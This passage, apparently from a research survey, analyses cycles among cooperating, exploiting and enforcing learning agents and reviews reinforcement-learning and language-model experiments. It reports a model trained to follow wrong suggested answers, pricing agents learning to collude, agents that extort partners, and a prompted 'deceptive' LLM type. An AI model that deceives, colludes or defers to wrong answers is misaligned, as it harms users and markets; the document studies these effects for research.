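An agent with p = 0.95 and q = 0.1 cooperates 95 per cent of the time with an unconditional cooperator, 67 per cent of the time with a copy of itself and 10 per cent of the time with an exploiter. An observer who counted only its actions would place it near a different part of the triangle each time, although its policy never changed.

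Such a policy can also change how its partner behaves. McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, paired a fixed strategy with a learner that tries to raise only its own payoff. Against most fixed strategies, the learner does best by always defecting. Tit for tat gives both players the same long-run payoff whatever the learner does, so the learner can raise its own payoff only by raising its partner's, and it quickly learns to cooperate. Against "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one, the learner also comes to cooperate, but more slowly, and the fixed player may lose payoff in the meantime. McAvoy and colleagues call an agent that imposes such a relationship between the payoffs an enforcer, although it does not fine its partner. Enforcers in the population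 model displace exploiters, whereas this kind keeps the exploiter in the game and turns it into a cooperator.

Conditional policies can still stop deterring defection. In Mandal and colleagues' equations, the speed at which selection changes q contains the factor 1 − p. When p is close to 1, agents nearly always answer cooperation with cooperation, so defection hardly ever occurs. Their response to it, q, then hardly affects their payoff and can drift up or down by chance. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited), constant defection against an agent with p = 1 earns 1 + 3q per round and constant cooperation earns 3. Constant defection therefore earns more once q exceeds two thirds. Earlier sections described the drift from enforcers to cooperators as a change in a population's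 make-up, but it can also happen within one policy if its response to defection drifts while defection is absent.

Counting actions would miss this change, because the agents keep cooperating until an exploiter arrives. A developer can detect the change by testing each policy against fixed partners, including exploiters, and classifying the policy by all its responses.

### Successions without a fixed order

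When strategies can depend on the history of play, there are infinitely many of them, so a model with three strategies can't cover them all. García and van Veelen report that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no strategy is safe against every sequence of mutants if the game is likely enough to continue after each round.

The argument depends on neutral mutants, which earn exactly as much as the established strategy and can therefore spread by chance. A neutral mutant may be vulnerable to a third strategy that could not have spread before. The collapse of tit for tat through unconditional cooperation is one such indirect invasion. Universal defection can end in the same way. In a population of defectors, a strategy that defects in the first round and then copies its partner earns the same as constant defection. If it becomes common, a strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying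 can invade, because its opening moves lead to lasting cooperation with the copiers.

García and van Veelen used van Veelen's notion of robustness to prove that such a path leads out of every equilibrium. They also simulated the process with strategies represented as finite automata, which are machines with internal states, an action for each state and rules for moving between states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change an action or redirect a transition, with no upper limit on the number of states. The populations moved from one Nash equilibrium to another, with different levels of cooperation. Indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of these moves in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

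Cooperation rises and collapses in a long, irregular succession, and the strategies responsible keep changing instead of following a predictable three-way cycle. According to García and van Veelen, making strategies more sophisticated doesn't prevent this. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on how agents explore new strategies than on how intelligent the strategies are.

The theorem shows that a destabilising sequence of mutants exists, and the simulated mutations could produce any automaton. In AI training, however, a gradient method moves a policy in small steps towards higher reward and may never produce the mutants in that sequence. A training run may therefore stay at the equilibrium it has reached, even though every equilibrium is unstable in theory.

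García and van Veelen also simplify an irregular succession of strategies by describing each state of the population as the smallest set of strategies that covers 90 per cent of it, then counting the moves between these states. Researchers could similarly group trained policies by their responses and estimate how often each group is replaced by each of the others, without assuming that the moves form a cycle.

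### Behaviours that share parameters

In the replicator equation, a strategy's growth depends only on its own payoff and the average. A neural network breaks this rule because one set of parameters produces all its behaviours. Suppose that an update raises the score of action i in situation A by following that score's gradient, ∇yᵢ(A). To a first approximation, the score of action j in situation B then changes by

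η a ∇yᵢ(A) · ∇yⱼ(B),

where η is the step size and a is how much better than average the first action was. In a policy with a separate number for every action and situation, the product of the two gradients is zero. In a neural network it usually isn't. Training an agent to report mistakes in other agents' code could, for example, make it readier to penalise agents that skip their upkeep.

Such spillover can revive a strategy that training has nearly eliminated. The action that needed about 500,000 units of time to recover from one in a million under plain softmax policy gradient would reach one half in about 138 units if updates in other situations raised its score by 0.1 per unit relative to the alternatives, however rarely the agent tried it. Spillover therefore weakens the closed edges that sustain a heteroclinic cycle, because a nearly absent strategy can start to grow at a corner where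 its own payoff would make it decline. In the bounty model, enforcers lose ground among cooperators at a rate of 0.2. Under exponential weights, a steady spillover of 0.25 towards enforcement would make them gain ground instead and end the cycle.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured an effect of this kind in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included another person's suggested answer, which was right a fixed proportion of the time. They then tested the model on separate questions where the suggestion was always wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The reward did not depend on agreeing with the suggestion, but agreeing had often coincided with being correct.

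Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give every output a score s for some trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If an output's score stays the same across the update, the average level T of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait becomes more common if the update, on the whole, raised the probability of the outputs that show it. The formula is exact, but it needs the probabilities after the update, so it can account for a change but not predict it. A trait must also already be present to spread. In a test with a table of 8,192 prompt–action pairs, a trait that appeared in none of them could not spread, even if it would have been associated with high reward. A trait is much less likely to be completely absent from a language model, because the model gives some probability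 to almost any text.

Researchers are trying to explain these covariances. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a smaller unit than the whole agent, namely computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through training. On that description, tendencies to exploit and to enforce could compete within a single network. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI study how to use spillover. They train models on traits such as fairness in realistic situations and examine whether the effect extends to domains outside the training.

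A developer modelling a policing game can correct for the spillover by measuring it. After a batch of updates in one situation, they can test the policy in all the others and add the observed changes to the growth rates in the model. These corrections will change as the network does, so they need to be remeasured regularly.

### Learning within an episode

A policy that reads the history of an encounter can adapt during it, even if its parameters stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents to play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. The fixed opponent had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers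 did not tell the agent which kind of opponent it was facing.

The agents converged to cooperation under two training methods, one of them a standard policy-gradient method. When Weis and colleagues revealed each opponent's identity at the start, the agents converged to mutual defection. They also converged to defection when they trained only against each other, but that version removed the initial training on games between fixed opponents as well as the variety of partners.

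To find the mechanism, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

1. An agent that trains against many fixed opponents learns to work out an opponent's strategy during the match and respond in the way that pays best.
2. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learns to extort it. It makes cooperation the first agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains.
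3. Two extorting agents, trained against each other, each push the other towards cooperation, first within a match and then, as updates reinforce the change, across matches.

None of these agents is purely a cooperator, an exploiter or an enforcer. The extorting agent exploits its partner while giving it a reason to cooperate, and cooperation spreads without a separate group that gives up reward to police the others. The agents learn in two ways at once, quickly within a match and slowly through changes to their parameters, so a single growth rate per strategy can't describe both.

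The fixed opponents may also help keep cooperation in place. Because half of all matches are against randomly chosen strategies, the agents keep meeting partners that defect, and training keeps rewarding a good response to them. Without such partners, a conditional policy's deterrent can drift away. The evidence comes from two-player games with small networks, and each agent has much less influence over any one partner when hundreds of users share a resource.

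One can include in-context adaptation in a payoff table by treating the rule for adapting as part of the strategy. "Start by cooperating and adjust quickly" and "start by cooperating and never adjust" then become separate rows, each with the payoff it earns over a full match.

### Payoffs that change during training

A correct table can go out of date as agents keep learning. In the bounty model with a bounty of 2, enforcers grow among exploiters at a rate of 0.5 if they catch every exploiter they meet. Suppose that exploiters learn to evade 30 per cent of penalties, and that the enforcer neither pays for an evaded penalty nor receives a bounty for it. The enforcer's net income from policing drops from 1.7 to 1.19 per exploiter, while cooperating and monitoring still cost it 1.2, so its growth rate becomes slightly negative. The table from early in training predicts widening swings, but exploitation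 is now stable.

Developers also change rewards on purpose, often because they have noticed the behaviour the model describes. A company that sees exploitation rise may increase the bounty before the enforcers would have recovered on their own. The next turn of the cycle then depends on the company's decision as much as on the original payoffs.

Payoffs can also depend on the agents' past behaviour. Mandal and colleagues varied the payoff table between two extremes according to the state of a shared resource, which cooperation in turn affects. For some parameter values, they found stable oscillations in both the resource and the agents' responses. In the computing pool, upkeep might be worth little when the disks are nearly empty and a great deal when they are nearly full. Changing payoffs can therefore produce a cycle that a fixed table would not predict, or end one that it would. The model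 can include the cause as another variable if it is measurable, like free disk space, but if agents are simply becoming more skilled, someone has to estimate the table again.

### Estimating the game from the agents

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is the standard method for estimating such tables. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than two decades of it, in applications from auctions to cybersecurity. The analyst doesn't write down the payoffs but obtains them from simulated play:

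1. Choose a set of strategies that the simulator can run.
2. Simulate matches between them, and record the average payoff to each strategy in each combination.
3. Analyse the resulting table, for example by finding its equilibria or applying the replicator equation.
4. Look for new strategies that would do well against the result, add them, and simulate the missing combinations.
5. Repeat until the conclusions stop changing or the budget runs out.

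A popular automated version, PSRO, uses reinforcement learning to train the new strategies in the fourth step, so a strategy in the table can be far more complex than a single action. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses "policy" for what an agent follows in the original game and "strategy" or "style of play" for a row of the estimated table. Many policies can belong to one style.

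Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, applied the method to pricing programs that may learn to keep prices high together. They sorted trained policies by two measurements. The first is how well a policy and a given partner do together. The second is what the policy and its opponent each earn when the opponent is the one that earns the most against it. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation both score well with a cooperative partner, but only tit for tat still does well against its best-responding opponent, because that opponent earns the most by cooperating. The second measurement therefore separates agents that deter exploitation from agents that do well only because no one has tried to exploit them.

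Luo and colleagues then combined each group of policies with rules for adapting during play. When the sellers had equal costs, every learning algorithm they examined had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion once sellers could choose their strategies. Earlier work had found that collusion persisted under unequal costs, but both sellers in that work used the same algorithm. Two separately trained programs, paired without further adaptation, could earn less than they would have under ordinary competition. An agent's behavior with its training partner is therefore a poor guide to how to classify it.

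According to *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), if every entry in a table estimated from sampled matches is within ε of its true value, an equilibrium of that table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. If the errors are at most 0.05, for example, no player can gain more than 0.1 by switching to another strategy in the table. Predicting a cycle takes more precision. At a bounty of 3, enforcers grow among exploiters at 1.5 and exploiters decline among enforcers at 1.8, which gives widening swings, but with estimates of 1.7 and 1.6 the same formula gives coexistence. Small rates take the most matches to measure accurately. Cooperators displace enforcers at a rate of 0.2, and if payoffs vary between matches with a standard deviation of 1, estimating that rate to within about 0.02 takes some 5,000 matches for each of the two pairings involved.

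Wellman and colleagues stress that the estimated game is still a model. The simulator may differ from the real environment, and the table covers only the strategies someone thought to include. The table records what each style earns, not how an update changes the network, so it can't solve the problem of shared parameters.

### When three types are enough

A coarse description may still work despite these objections. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation for how a population of learning agents spreads out over a continuous range of policies. Its main term has the same form as the replicator equation. Random variation in learning adds a diffusion term, which spreads agents to neighbouring policies. If the policies form three clusters with little movement between them, adding up this equation over each cluster gives approximately the three-strategy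 model.

The Price equation makes the condition more precise. Let the trait be "belongs to type i", with a score of 1 for outputs of that type and 0 for all others. Its average level is then the type's share xᵢ. If an update multiplies the probability of these outputs by ωᵢ on average, the formula becomes

Δxᵢ = xᵢ (ωᵢ − 1).

This holds for any network and any fixed classification. It becomes the replicator equation if ωᵢ − 1 is proportional to the type's payoff advantage, uᵢ − ū. A three-type model can therefore predict well even if each type contains thousands of policies, as long as reward explains most of the change in each type's total probability. Spillover between behaviours matters only as far as it disturbs that relationship.

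The agents within each of the three types also have to stay similar. If the "enforcer" group gradually fills with agents that penalise only easy targets, its average payoff changes even if its share of the population doesn't. The general pattern of moving from cooperation to defection and back still appears even in García and van Veelen's much richer simulations, so the level of cooperation may be easier to predict than the strategies that produce it.

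### A test against later checkpoints

A developer can measure whether three types suffice in a particular training system. This requires saved versions of the agents, called checkpoints, from several points in training.

The developer first decides how to classify the agents. Each agent plays a partner that always cooperates, a partner that always exploits and a copy of itself. Agents that usually exploit the cooperative partner are exploiters. Among the rest, those that usually penalise the exploiting partner are enforcers and the others are cooperators. Agents whose behaviour changes sharply during a match go into a fourth group, and if that group is large, three types are too few to describe the population. When all agents share one policy, the developer classifies matches instead of agents.

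The next step is to simulate matches between the types, which gives the payoff table, the six invasion rates and a prediction of which shares will rise. If the population is near the mixture, the table also predicts the period. In the symmetric case, one cycle takes about 21.8/(g + l) units of time, or 7.3 units for a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. Comparing two early checkpoints shows how many training updates equal one unit. If a type that earns 0.1 more than the average grows by 1 per cent in 20 updates, one unit corresponds to 200 updates, so a full cycle should take about 1,450 updates. Predicting wider swings requires a simulation that includes the system's entropy reward and any inflow of new agents.

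The developer records the prediction and then classifies the later checkpoints. Predicting the order of the three types correctly is weak evidence, because a cycle can run in only two directions, so a guess would be right half the time. The period and the size of successive swings are harder to predict by luck. The model should also do better than two simple forecasts, one that the shares will stay as they are and one that the latest trend will continue.

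A second payoff table, estimated from the later checkpoints, helps explain a failure. If the invasion rates have changed, the original table was out of date. If the rates are the same but a type grew while earning less than average, spillover is a likely cause. If the agents pass the classification tests as before but treat each other differently in ordinary matches, they may be recognising partners or adapting in ways the tests don't detect.

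Changing the rewards gives a clearer result than observation alone. The developer can copy a run at a checkpoint where exploiters are common and enforcers are still present, then remove the bounty from one copy and keep it in the other. Under the model, enforcers should recover only where the bounty remains. If they recover in both copies, something other than the estimated payoff is causing the recovery.

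## What experiments with populations of reinforcement learners show

No published experiment appears to have tracked the shares of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers during training and compared them with a forecast. But several researchers have trained agents by reinforcement learning in related games, and their results are relevant to all four views.

### Two hundred thousand learners

In the largest of these simulations, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) gave each of 200,000 agents its own softmax policy for rock-paper-scissors. The starting policies were scattered around an even mixture of the three moves. At every step, the program paired all the agents at random, and each agent updated its policy after that one encounter. In one version the agents used plain policy gradient, and in another they used LOLA, which anticipates the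 opponent's next learning step.

The policy-gradient learners changed strategy erratically at first, then split into three groups of about equal size: one almost always played rock, one paper and one scissors. After about 4,000 steps, one group had by chance become slightly larger than the others. A few agents at a time then switched to the action that beats the largest group, which made a different group the largest, and the population kept cycling slowly.

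Both the sorting and the slow pace arise because softmax policy gradient makes only tiny updates near corners. With the step size of 1 that Bouteiller and colleagues used, an agent that plays all three moves equally often raises its probability of playing paper from 33 to 45 per cent after one encounter with a pure rock player. Against the same opponent, an agent that plays rock 99 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally raises it only from 0.5 to 0.5025 per cent. Agents therefore move a long way after every encounter while they are in the middle of the triangle, but tend to stay near a corner once they happen to come close to one.

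This result supports the first view because the population never stopped cycling, and the third because most agents were stuck at any given time. It also suggests that a model with three fixed types can become more accurate during training, since these agents were free to mix strategies and ended up playing nearly pure ones. However, the simulation used standard rock-paper-scissors payoffs, so it couldn't show whether larger losses would have widened the swings.

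All the LOLA learners quickly converged to the even mixture, even when 70 per cent of the population used plain policy gradient, and they led those agents to converge to it too. This favours the second view, although few training systems use LOLA. In the stag hunt, the policy-gradient population settled on hunting alone, the safer option, while the LOLA population settled on hunting together. With a payoff of 1.8 for a joint hunt and 1 for hunting alone, a mixed population settled on hunting together only if more than 86 per cent of it used LOLA.

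### Why random matching matters

The average policy of the whole population stayed near an equilibrium in all these games, but Bouteiller and colleagues caution that random matching produces this result. With random partners, the expected payoff of an action depends only on the population's average policy. If that average gives all three actions equal probability, no agent has a steady incentive to change. This is true whether the population is split into three groups that each play a single action or every agent mixes actions.

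Their counterexample is the hawk-dove game, in which two agents compete for food. A hawk takes 2 from a dove and leaves it nothing, two doves get 1 each, and two hawks injure each other. If each injured hawk loses 2, random matching leads to a population that is one-third hawks. With permanent pairs, each pair would settle on one hawk and one dove, so half the population would be hawks.

In rock-paper-scissors, agents in permanent pairs would react to their partners rather than to the largest group in the population. Each pair would follow its own cycle, and the average over many pairs could look steady even though every pair was still cycling. A company that assigns its agents to standing teams should therefore not expect the pattern Bouteiller and colleagues found.

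Policies trained in pairs can also be very predictable. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) trained agents against separately learning copies in matches of 1,000 rounds, then tested them against 43 programs from earlier competitions. A Q-learner that remembered one round lost by an average of 531 points per match, and by 995 to its toughest opponent. A Q-learner that remembered ten rounds broke even on average and lost to its toughest opponent by about 9. Damping the agents with entropy bonuses or more random choice of actions also made them harder to exploit, but these are scores of agents at their best, so they don't show whether the policies had stopped cycling.

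### A whole population in one network

*Coevolutionary Neural Population Models* (Moran and Pollack, 2018) describes an experiment in which cooperators, exploiters and a kind of enforcer all appear. One small neural network represents the entire population. It turns ten random numbers into a strategy, so 10,000 sets of numbers produce 10,000 members. Training adjusts the network to raise the payoffs its members earn against one another.

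The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random errors in 1 per cent of moves. The four available strategies were to always cooperate, always defect, play tit for tat, or do the opposite of the partner's last move. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with equal shares of these strategies keeps changing without settling or repeating a simple cycle.

Gradient training reproduced this only when Moran and Pollack made each member put at least 90 per cent of its probability on one strategy. The strategies then rose and fell in the predicted order, but often with higher and longer peaks than predicted. Runs that started with the same share of each strategy turned out very differently. Even in the more successful runs, the swings grew until the population stopped changing for long periods. In some runs, this happened early and left almost nothing but tit for tat and its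 opposite. The replicator equation also moves slowly near that mixture, but the network's stalling had another cause: its outputs had become so extreme that the gradients were close to zero.

When members could mix freely, the population moved steadily to always defecting. Moran and Pollack traced this to shared parameters. Tit for tat can outperform defectors only once the unconditional cooperators that defectors exploit are gone, and only if enough tit-for-tat players remain. The gradients at the network's outputs lowered unconditional cooperation much faster than tit for tat, which favoured this outcome. But the same internal weights controlled both strategies, so both declined at almost the same rate, and too little tit for tat was left for it to recover.

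This is the most direct evidence for the fourth view. The payoffs and initial shares were the same in both versions, and the outcome depended on whether the network could change one strategy without changing another. The difference matters less in simple games. In a hawk-dove game, both versions reached the predicted equilibrium of seven-twelfths hawks. A network with only ten hidden units may also link its strategies more tightly than a large one would.

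### Oscillation without a cyclic game

Learning agents can oscillate even when the payoffs contain no cycle. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent keeps one estimate of the value of cooperating and one of defecting, and applies softmax to these estimates to choose an action. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents can't punish, and they don't remember earlier moves.

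In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and cooperated almost all the time for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down, and the agents eventually began to oscillate permanently. A developer who had stopped this run after a million steps would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate. Another pair started at 0.5 and 0.48 and began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps.

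This happens because a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Suppose agent B almost always defects, and agent A, facing a defector, cooperates about 27 per cent of the time. B's estimate for defecting is up to date, but its estimate for cooperating is old and too low. With accurate estimates, B would cooperate about 22 per cent of the time, but it tries cooperation so rarely that correcting the old estimate takes tens of thousands of steps.

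Once B starts to cooperate more, A earns more from both actions. A defects most of the time, so it learns that defecting pays more than before sooner than it learns the same about cooperating, and it almost stops cooperating. B's reward for defecting then falls, which makes B cooperate even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

This oscillation depends on the discount factor, the weight that an agent gives to future reward. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a softmax temperature of 1, the agents settle at about 23 per cent cooperation if the discount factor is below roughly 0.75. Above that value, a stable limit cycle surrounds the resting point, and agents with even slightly different starting policies converge to the cycle. The threshold changes with the temperature. The long cooperative phases also depend on the agents' initial estimates.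 These phases occurred when all estimates started near zero, but not when the estimates started near 25, the highest value possible at a discount factor of 0.8.

The standard link between Q-learning and the replicator equation with an entropy term does not capture any of this, because it assumes that an agent updates its estimates for all actions at every step. Some variants of Q-learning come close to meeting that assumption, for example by making larger updates to rarely used actions or learning from batches of thousands of encounters. In Goll and colleagues' example, the corresponding equations settle within a few hundred steps, whatever the discount factor.

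Old information has a similar effect in *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, where very long memories make agents respond to a population that has since changed. Oscillations in cooperation are therefore weak evidence that enforcers, cooperators and exploiters are replacing one another. Researchers would also need to show that the payoffs favour each replacement at the time it happens.

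### A cycle that learning removed

The opposite can also happen. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a public goods game whose payoffs do form a cycle. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid and let them cooperate, exploit or abstain for a fixed income. Earlier research had found that when agents in this game copy successful neighbours, waves of the three strategies follow one another across the grid. When the agents used Q-learning instead, the waves disappeared and the share of agents using each strategy became steady.

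The payoffs were still cyclic, as in the earlier models with abstainers. When Zheng and colleagues followed a single agent in the settled population, the ranking of its estimates for the three actions kept changing. So the population looked stable while its members kept switching actions. One likely reason is that these agents learned from their own rewards instead of copying their neighbours, so a successful strategy could not spread across the grid as a wave.

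Most agents also learned a policy outside the three strategies, tending to cooperate when cooperators outnumbered exploiters among their neighbours and to abstain otherwise. This kept exploiters rare. Cooperation became possible once the pot grew by a factor of about 2.0. When agents could not abstain, the factor had to reach 3.3 for Q-learners and 4.6 for agents that copied their neighbours.

The experiment shows that a cyclic game does not always produce visible cycles among learners, which fits the second and fourth views. The experiment used abstainers instead of enforcers, and its agents chose a random action 1 per cent of the time, so no strategy could disappear for long.

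Learning can steady a cycle even when the strategies stay fixed. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a spatial rock-paper-scissors model in which each species learns only where to move. In an earlier version without learning, fast movement drove species extinct. Learners moved away from the species that beat them and stayed near the one they beat, which damped the oscillations and made extinction rare. Something similar might happen in the computing pool if enforcers learned which jobs exploiters prefer and exploiters learned to avoid enforcers.

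### Punishment that agents could not withhold

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, added fines to a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. The agents learned only whether to cooperate or defect. In every round, each cooperator had a 20 per cent chance of fining all the defectors next to it, and it lost some of its own payoff for each fine. Agents could not choose to cooperate and leave the punishing to others, so the cycle's step from enforcers to cooperators was missing.

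Without punishment, about 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When fining was cheap, cooperation increased smoothly with the size of the fine. When it was expensive, small fines reduced cooperation. At a cost of 0.4 per fine, cooperation fell almost to zero for fines of up to 0.62, but with a fine of 0.63 it dropped at first and then recovered to a high level. Agents had learned not to cooperate because doing so risked having to pay for punishment.

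Near such thresholds, the outcome could depend on chance. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, one run ended in widespread cooperation and another, with the same settings, in almost universal defection. Small clusters of cooperators formed in both runs, but they grew and merged only in the first. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it, the level of cooperation depended on whether the cost was rising or falling.

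Zhao and colleagues report no cycles. We would expect two stable outcomes when enforcement can resist being displaced once established but can't spread from very small numbers. However, they calculated their final levels from 500 steps after at least ten million steps of training, so those figures would not show a cycle much longer than 500 steps.

The agents also learned a form of retaliation that nobody had programmed. On average, they preferred to cooperate if at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood (including themselves) had cooperated, and to defect otherwise.

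### Agents that learned whether to punish

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) let agents decide for themselves whether to punish after each round of the prisoner's dilemma. Under direct punishment, the two partners decided whether to punish each other, while under third-party punishment two uninvolved agents made that decision. Each agent used deep Q-learning, which stores estimated values in a neural network, with separate networks for playing and punishing. In most experiments, five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each experiment 20 times.

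Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. In one set of experiments, an agent that punished a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. No agents learned to punish, and all populations ended in defection, even when agents could choose partners by reputation and punishing a defector improved the punisher's reputation. When the punisher got 12 back instead, each punishment of a defector earned a net 2, and cooperation emerged under every combination of mechanisms.

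These results fit the bounty condition, except that a smaller bounty was enough. In the earlier model, the bounty has to make up for both what an enforcer loses by punishing and what it gives up by cooperating. Here, an agent could keep defecting while it collected bounties for punishing other defectors, so a bounty slightly larger than the loss from punishing was enough. The population therefore escaped universal defection through a fourth type, exploiters that punish exploiters, much as it does when inspectors form a separate population.

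With direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators until about episode 140, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose quickly at about episode 350. By episode 475 few defectors were left, so punishment had become rare, and cooperation levelled off at a lower level than under the other mechanisms. When agents also chose their partners, roughly 10 per cent of agents remained defectors.

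Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, and did so sooner, but agents never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Using both kinds of punishment led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. It also produced the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many opportunities to punish unjustly. Total reward was highest with direct punishment and partner selection.

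Reputation helped agents choose partners but interfered with punishment. When agents could see reputations while deciding whom to punish, defection spread under both direct and third-party punishment. Experiments with populations of up to 30 agents gave broadly similar results.

After episode 750, populations with direct punishment and no partner selection had small fluctuations in which cooperation rose as punishment fell, then declined as punishment returned. Dasgupta and Musolesi interpret these fluctuations, which disappeared when partner selection was added, as cycles of defection and punishment.

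The payoffs may explain why the fluctuations were small. An agent that punishes only defectors loses no reward while everyone cooperates, so unconditional cooperators have no advantage over it. Enforcement can then decline by chance or for lack of practice, but not because cooperators earn higher payoffs. The learning method also made at least a fifth of punishment decisions at random, so punishment could never disappear during training.

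Individual runs may have swung more widely than the published curves, which are averages over 20 runs and 100 episodes. If 20 runs each swung by 30 percentage points at unrelated times, their average would typically swing by about 7 points. The data are therefore not enough to determine whether any single run went through a full cycle.

An earlier paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), also found that practice helps agents learn to enforce rules. The agents foraged for berries, some with a delayed poison, and could punish one another for breaking a taboo. A taboo on the poisonous berries helped agents avoid them. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry helped agents learn enforcement and compliance faster and more reliably. The extra taboo gives agents more violations to practise punishing, which could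 help when serious violations are rare. But the berries were plentiful and the 12 agents had no common resource to exploit, so the experiment didn't test whether exploiters return when enforcement lapses.

### Testing for lengthening stays

The table lists which strategies were available in each experiment and how the agents learned.

| experiment | cooperators, exploiters and enforcers? | update rule |
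|---|---|---|
| Bouteiller and colleagues | No, only rock, paper and scissors | softmax policy gradient or LOLA |
| Lanctot and colleagues | No, only rock, paper and scissors | Q-learning and several deep reinforcement learning methods |
| Moran and Pollack | Yes, with tit for tat as the enforcer | gradient ascent on one shared network, with the Adam optimiser |
| Goll and colleagues | No enforcers | Q-learning with softmax choice |
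| Zheng and colleagues (2024) | Abstainers instead of enforcers | Q-learning with 1 per cent random actions |
| Zhao and colleagues | No cooperators that never punish | Q-learning with 1 per cent random actions |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Yes, and exploiters could punish too | deep Q-learning |
| Köster and colleagues | Enforcers, but no shared resource to exploit | deep reinforcement learning |

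Only two of these experiments include all three strategies. Neither combines a bounty for catching exploiters with a constant penalty for being an enforcer, so neither has the payoffs that would drive every step of the cycle in the bounty model.

None of the eight studies tested for a heteroclinic cycle by measuring whether each stay near a corner lasted longer than the one before. The growing swings and long pauses in Moran and Pollack's experiment resemble such a cycle, but vanishing gradients could also have caused the pauses. The clearest signs so far come from equations and simplified learners, such as the zero-sum simulations by Fujimoto and colleagues. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) adds a model with punishment but no trained agents, in which the state of a shared environment and the players' behaviour influence each other.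 Under some conditions, the system approaches four corner states in turn on an expanding heteroclinic cycle.

Such a cycle could exist even if no one sees the stays lengthen. According to *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016), some heteroclinic cycles between two separate players are hard or impossible to observe in simulations. Exploration can also hide the lengthening. If random actions work like an inflow of 1 per cent and the next strategy grows at a rate of 1, no stay can last much longer than 4.6 units of time. If the first stay lasted one unit, the length of stays could double only twice before reaching that limit.

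Changing the amount of exploration would give a better test. Suppose a researcher lowers the minimum probability of every action from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the agents follow the replicator equation and the next strategy grows at a rate of 1, their longest stays near the corners should lengthen by about 2.3 units of time. If plain softmax policy gradient is holding them there, the stays should become roughly ten times as long. Repeating the run without the enforcement action would then show whether the oscillations resemble those of Goll and colleagues, which need no enforcers.

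## What experiments with language models show

Unlike the reinforcement learners described so far, a language model can already cooperate, exploit and enforce before an experiment begins. Experiments on populations of language models differ in what can change. In some, every model stays fixed and researchers calculate how its share of the population would grow or shrink, much as it might if users switched from one released model to another. In others, the agents' prompts (the instructions they read before starting work) are rewritten and the successful ones are passed on. Only changes to a model's weights (its parameters) count as training in the sense used so far.

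### Selection among fixed models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave one model, Kimi K2, three sets of instructions. One type of agent was told to maximise its score, a cooperative type was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a deceptive type was allowed to mislead its opponent. The agents wrote programs to play for them rather than choosing moves directly, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next one.

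One of the games was the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Under the replicator equation, score-maximisers took over this game from every starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. Neither game is cyclic, because in a cycle any population of only one type can be invaded by one of the absent types. The experiment also had no type that gave up points to punish others. The programs in the prisoner's dilemma soon became variants of tit for tat, so there were probably few unconditional cooperators to exploit.

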